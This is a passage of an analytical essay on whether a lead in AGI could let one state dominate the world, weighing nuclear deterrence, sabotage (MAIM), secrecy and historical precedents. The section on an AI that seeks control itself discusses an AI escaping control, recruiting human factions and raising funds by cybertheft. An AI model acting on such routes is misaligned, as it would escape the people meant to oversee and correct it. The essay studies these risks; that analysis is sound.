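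The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI can do this. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, he points to North Korea, which has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. The United States still cannot safely invade it and has failed to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less. He compares a crisis between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side may win if it cares more.

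To escape this, a leader would need a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon lists ways a rival could defeat both, even without AGI of its own. The rival could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, build decoys, smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities in advance, or move its missile submarines into a large lake, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

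*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, gives a formula for how much an attacker must stand to gain before a nuclear first strike is worth trying:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys every weapon that could retaliate, D is the damage the attacker suffers if any survive, and I is what the attacker gives up to make the attempt. Suppose the victim has 100 hidden weapons and the strike has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. Then π is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize has to be worth about 176. If the chance of destroying each weapon is 99.9%, π is about 90% and the prize need only be worth about 12.

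AI could change the calculation by making each shot slightly more reliable. But the leader would have to know that its chance was 99.9% rather than 99%, and Fearon's best argument is that the leader could not find out. It could not rehearse the attack, and a simulation would depend on guesses about where the weapons were and whether thousands of parts would work together. The game-theory paper assumes that the loser of a race to AGI could not retaliate, which Fearon disputes.

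Fearon's argument is weaker on timing, because countermeasures take years to build. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on submarine detection ten times faster from 2030. That would produce a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the US Navy has deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines. The national security leaders they interviewed did not claim to know whether such a speed-up would happen. The paper lists as unknown when AI will accelerate militarily useful science, whether computing power will decide national strength, and how well states will be able to keep secrets. AI has since made major discoveries in mathematics, but finding submarines also takes sensors, ships and trials at sea.

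A lead in military research has not been enough on its own to produce decisive control. Pruet and colleagues report that in 2016 the United States spent $78.1 billion on defence research, more than seven times as much as all the other members of the OECD combined, a group of mostly rich countries that excludes China and Russia. The spending helped keep American weapons ahead but did not let the United States control Afghanistan.

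Even against countries without nuclear weapons, better planning might bring fewer easy victories than people expect. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the German conquest of France in 1940 as an example. Germany deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come, but the Allies could have cut off the attacking army if they had noticed sooner. An AGI might have found the same plan, but the plan would still have been a gamble. Weisiger adds that in Ukraine each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and nets.

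These wars were between fairly equal armies, so they are weak evidence about a leader with weapons decades ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues compare that case to the conquistadors, writing that a country alone with superintelligence "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". But the Spaniards won only with a far larger army of local allies, so the comparison fits an actor that wins by recruiting other people's armies better than one whose weapons are irresistible.

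### Using the lead before it runs out

An AI lead could be quicker to use than any earlier lead. The United States had to train crews and assemble each atomic bomb before it could use its monopoly. A trained AI needs no such preparation, because its owner can run as many copies as its computers can handle. This matters most for hacking, which Weisiger calls the most plausible area for AGI to far outperform people. He notes, though, that even Russia, with every reason to use every cyberattack it has, has not disabled Ukrainian society.

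Physical weapons would take longer. Fearon writes that even if an AGI worked out how to make drone swarms extremely effective, someone would still have to build the factories, and an army would have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones, with different branches wanting different things. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, assumes that major armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb AGI. Weisiger adds that drones and other equipment would not last long in battle, so an army using AGI could fight only as fast as its factories could replace them.

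The precedents mostly suggest that new technology takes a long time to put to use. American factories took about half a century to gain much from electricity. An army at war can move much faster, as Ukraine has with drones. AI could speed up both design and decision-making, and robots might eventually build the factories. But the current AI lead is short. If it lasts six months and an army needs two years to adopt the technology, the leader will lose its advantage before it can use it.

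Secrecy could lengthen an AI company's lead. Britain had to hide machines that stood in hundreds of mills, while an AI company might keep its best system to itself. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will be able to make important discoveries inside a data centre that outsiders can barely observe. Such work would be easier to hide than the Manhattan Project, which needed whole new towns and had Soviet spies inside it.

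Katzke and Futerman think that a project on the necessary scale would probably be impossible to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues agree, and say that to steal secrets from most AI companies, a spy would need only an unknown flaw in the messaging program Slack or in the iPhone. AI may also make theft less necessary. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, a way to send coded messages without first sharing a secret key, and kept it secret for years, but outside researchers found it independently. Pruet and colleagues suggest that a good enough AI could rediscover a rival's technical secrets in the same way. Secrecy would therefore hide the leader's progress best from rivals whose own AI was far behind, who matter least.

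### Rivals who can see it coming

Atahualpa did not know what Pizarro intended, but anyone in Beijing or Moscow can read Americans explaining how superintelligence could give the United States control of the world. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that a rival might accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent this.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others, but they expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to a strategic monopoly. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed itself. A rival would start by spying. It could then bribe or blackmail insiders to corrupt a model's training, launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power, and finally use missiles. Building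 data centres underground to protect them would take three to five times as long.

Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, he argues, and neither would know when to attack, because superintelligence would probably arrive through many small, uneven improvements. He also thinks MAIM would reverse the conditions that kept the peace during the Cold War. Peace then depended on each side's confidence that it could survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas MAIM would have each side constantly ready to strike first.

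Past preventive attacks support Mazarr on missiles. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but neither target had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not, even though China had no bomb until 1964. Covert sabotage has a better record. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian machines for enriching uranium without starting a war. Sabotage would not have to do much damage to an AI project, since a delay of a few months could erase a lead of the same length.

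Mueller points out that a state with AGI might also sabotage its rivals' projects to stay ahead. He thinks China might prefer not to attack, and instead let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the result and put it to better use. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that China does not yet seem bent on racing. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two sides could easily disagree about who is ahead.

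Pruet and colleagues explain why a rival's choice to attack or wait depends on how AI progress responds to added resources. If each increase in resources brings a modest improvement, the rival loses more by attacking than by waiting. If crossing a threshold would make the leader dominant, attacking looks better. A gradual lead would therefore provoke less sabotage but also give the leader less power.

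A follower can also make itself hard to defeat. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend this for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They regard an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, as a serious danger in itself. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against its rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. A follower that did the same could survive being behind for a while, much as the Soviet Union survived the American nuclear monopoly.

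Balancing seems more likely against an AI leader than against most past leaders, because rivals have more warning and a small group can do useful sabotage without an alliance. Gradual progress is the main reason rivals could wait too long.

### An AI that seeks control itself

Neither Truman nor Eisenhower would start a preventive war. AI might weaken such restraint. Officials interviewed by Pruet and colleagues worried that it would make war politically easier, since machines have no families at home. A ruler whose soldiers and officials were obedient AIs would also need far fewer people to agree to a war.

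The AI itself might also seek control. Rendall and colleagues write that superintelligence could replace the present system of independent states with a hierarchy, and that if it escaped human control, it "might itself become the hierarch". Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to defeat every other superpower's military would be just as dangerous to the country that built it. They add that losing control is most likely under the same very fast progress that a decisive advantage requires. Hendrycks and colleagues think that letting AI research run itself at full speed would lead to a loss of control by default. They fear that officials might accept a risk of more than 10% rather than fall behind a rival. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

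Cortés is a better precedent for an AI that escapes human control than for the power of weapons. Far from home and with a goal of his own, he defied his employer, the governor of Cuba, and won over the army sent to arrest him. He also won by offering Tlaxcala the defeat of an enemy it already hated. An AI could recruit people in the same way, since it could find a faction in almost any country that wanted help against another. Weisiger argues that no message, however clever, could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, but the Tlaxcaltecs thought they were serving theirs. Hendrycks and colleagues add that an AI could raise money by cybertheft, as North Korea has.

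The conquest of the Mexica is a limited guide to what an escaped AI could do. Smallpox struck the Mexica before the final siege, and they had never fought Europeans before Cortés arrived. By contrast, people have been writing about dangerous AI for decades. An escaped AI would also depend at first on power stations and computers that people could switch off.

Nuclear weapons might not deter an AI as they deter a state. Deterrence works on a government because its cities and its rule are at risk. An AI spread across data centres in many countries would have no city to lose, and the government it was undermining could hardly bomb its own territory. The AI would still need electricity and working chip factories, so it might still want to avoid a nuclear war. Fearon lists AI systems that themselves threaten security among the problems other people have raised, but says he has no considered view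 of it.

### Ruling afterwards

Weisiger doubts that AI would solve the problem that defeated the United States in Iraq and Afghanistan, where it had more than enough military power. He thinks people might resist harder if they suspected that every message from the occupier was AI propaganda. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime "unshakable". Both could be right, because they describe rulers with different aims. The United States wanted Afghans to run a friendly government of their own. A ruler content to watch everyone and punish opponents would not need their consent, and AI could do the work of the many informers and police that such a regime used to need. This is where AI might differ most from earlier weapons, but no government has yet used it to hold a conquered country.

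### When to set a base rate aside

It is easy both to claim that AI is different and to find a precedent that seems to fit. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American leaders decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. They mainly compared Vietnam with Korea, where the United States had stopped a communist invasion. They used the comparison to judge what was at stake, and concluded from it that they could win and that attacking the North too hard might bring in China. George Ball, a senior official who opposed the war, had already listed the differences. South Korea had a stable government, American troops there had a United Nations mandate, and the enemy had invaded openly with an army. Khong concluded that leaders tend to choose analogies based on surface similarities and keep them even when the evidence turns against them.

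In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May recommended that before using a precedent, officials write down what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming, then list the similarities and differences between the two cases. One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier in New Jersey died of a virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. Russell Alexander, one of the government's advisers, had asked what new evidence would make the government stop and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody gave him a proper answer.

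The conquistador comparison has begun to spread in the same way. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes it when describing what a superintelligent "wonder weapon" might do. Such beliefs affect what people are prepared to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants had to respond to the sudden arrival of AGI. Those who thought it gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

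Ignoring differences is a mistake too. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, it is right to overrule it on learning that he has just broken his leg. Meehl and his colleagues later found that experts who were free to overrule a formula usually did worse than the formula, because they made too many exceptions.

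A reasonable rule is to name the step at which AI differs from the precedents, give evidence for the difference, and change only the probability of that step. The five historical leads gave an estimate of 1/7, or 14%, for world dominance. To apply the rule, we have to divide that figure among the five steps. If we generously count the nuclear monopoly as large enough to win, one lead in five passed the first step, and Laplace's rule gives it a chance of 2/7. The other four steps must then have a combined chance of one half, or about 0.84 each:

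2/7 × 0.84⁴ ≈ 1/7

The best-documented difference is that an AI leader's rivals have nuclear arsenals. Evidence that such arsenals restrain a stronger power includes North Korea's survival and Kennedy's refusal to strike first when the United States had about nine times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Suppose someone mostly persuaded by Fearon thinks that a leader that would otherwise win has a one in four chance of overcoming those arsenals. The probability of the first step then falls from 2/7 to 1/14, and the chance of world dominance falls to 3.6%.

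Someone persuaded by Hendrycks and colleagues would change the same number in the other direction. The table leaves the other four steps alone.

| Chance that the lead is large enough to win | Chance of world dominance |
|---|---|
| 1/14 (arsenals usually hold) | 3.6% |
| 2/7 (same as past leads) | 14% |
| 0.6 | 30% |
| 1 (superintelligence always wins) | 50% |

In this estimate, even a leader certain to win a war would have only a 50% chance of dominating the world. Raising that chance much further would require changing another step, with separate evidence for the change. The obvious reason to do so is that the steps are correlated, since a leader able to disarm a nuclear power could probably also deter sabotage and suppress revolts. However, the current AI lead is a few months, which is a good reason to lower the chance that a lead lasts until its holder can use it.

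Alexander's question also applies to the first step. The probability of that step should rise if a navy begins to track its rivals' missile submarines continuously, or if a missile defence works against a large attack with decoys. It should fall if nuclear states finish hardening their command systems before AI makes much progress on submarine tracking or missile defence.
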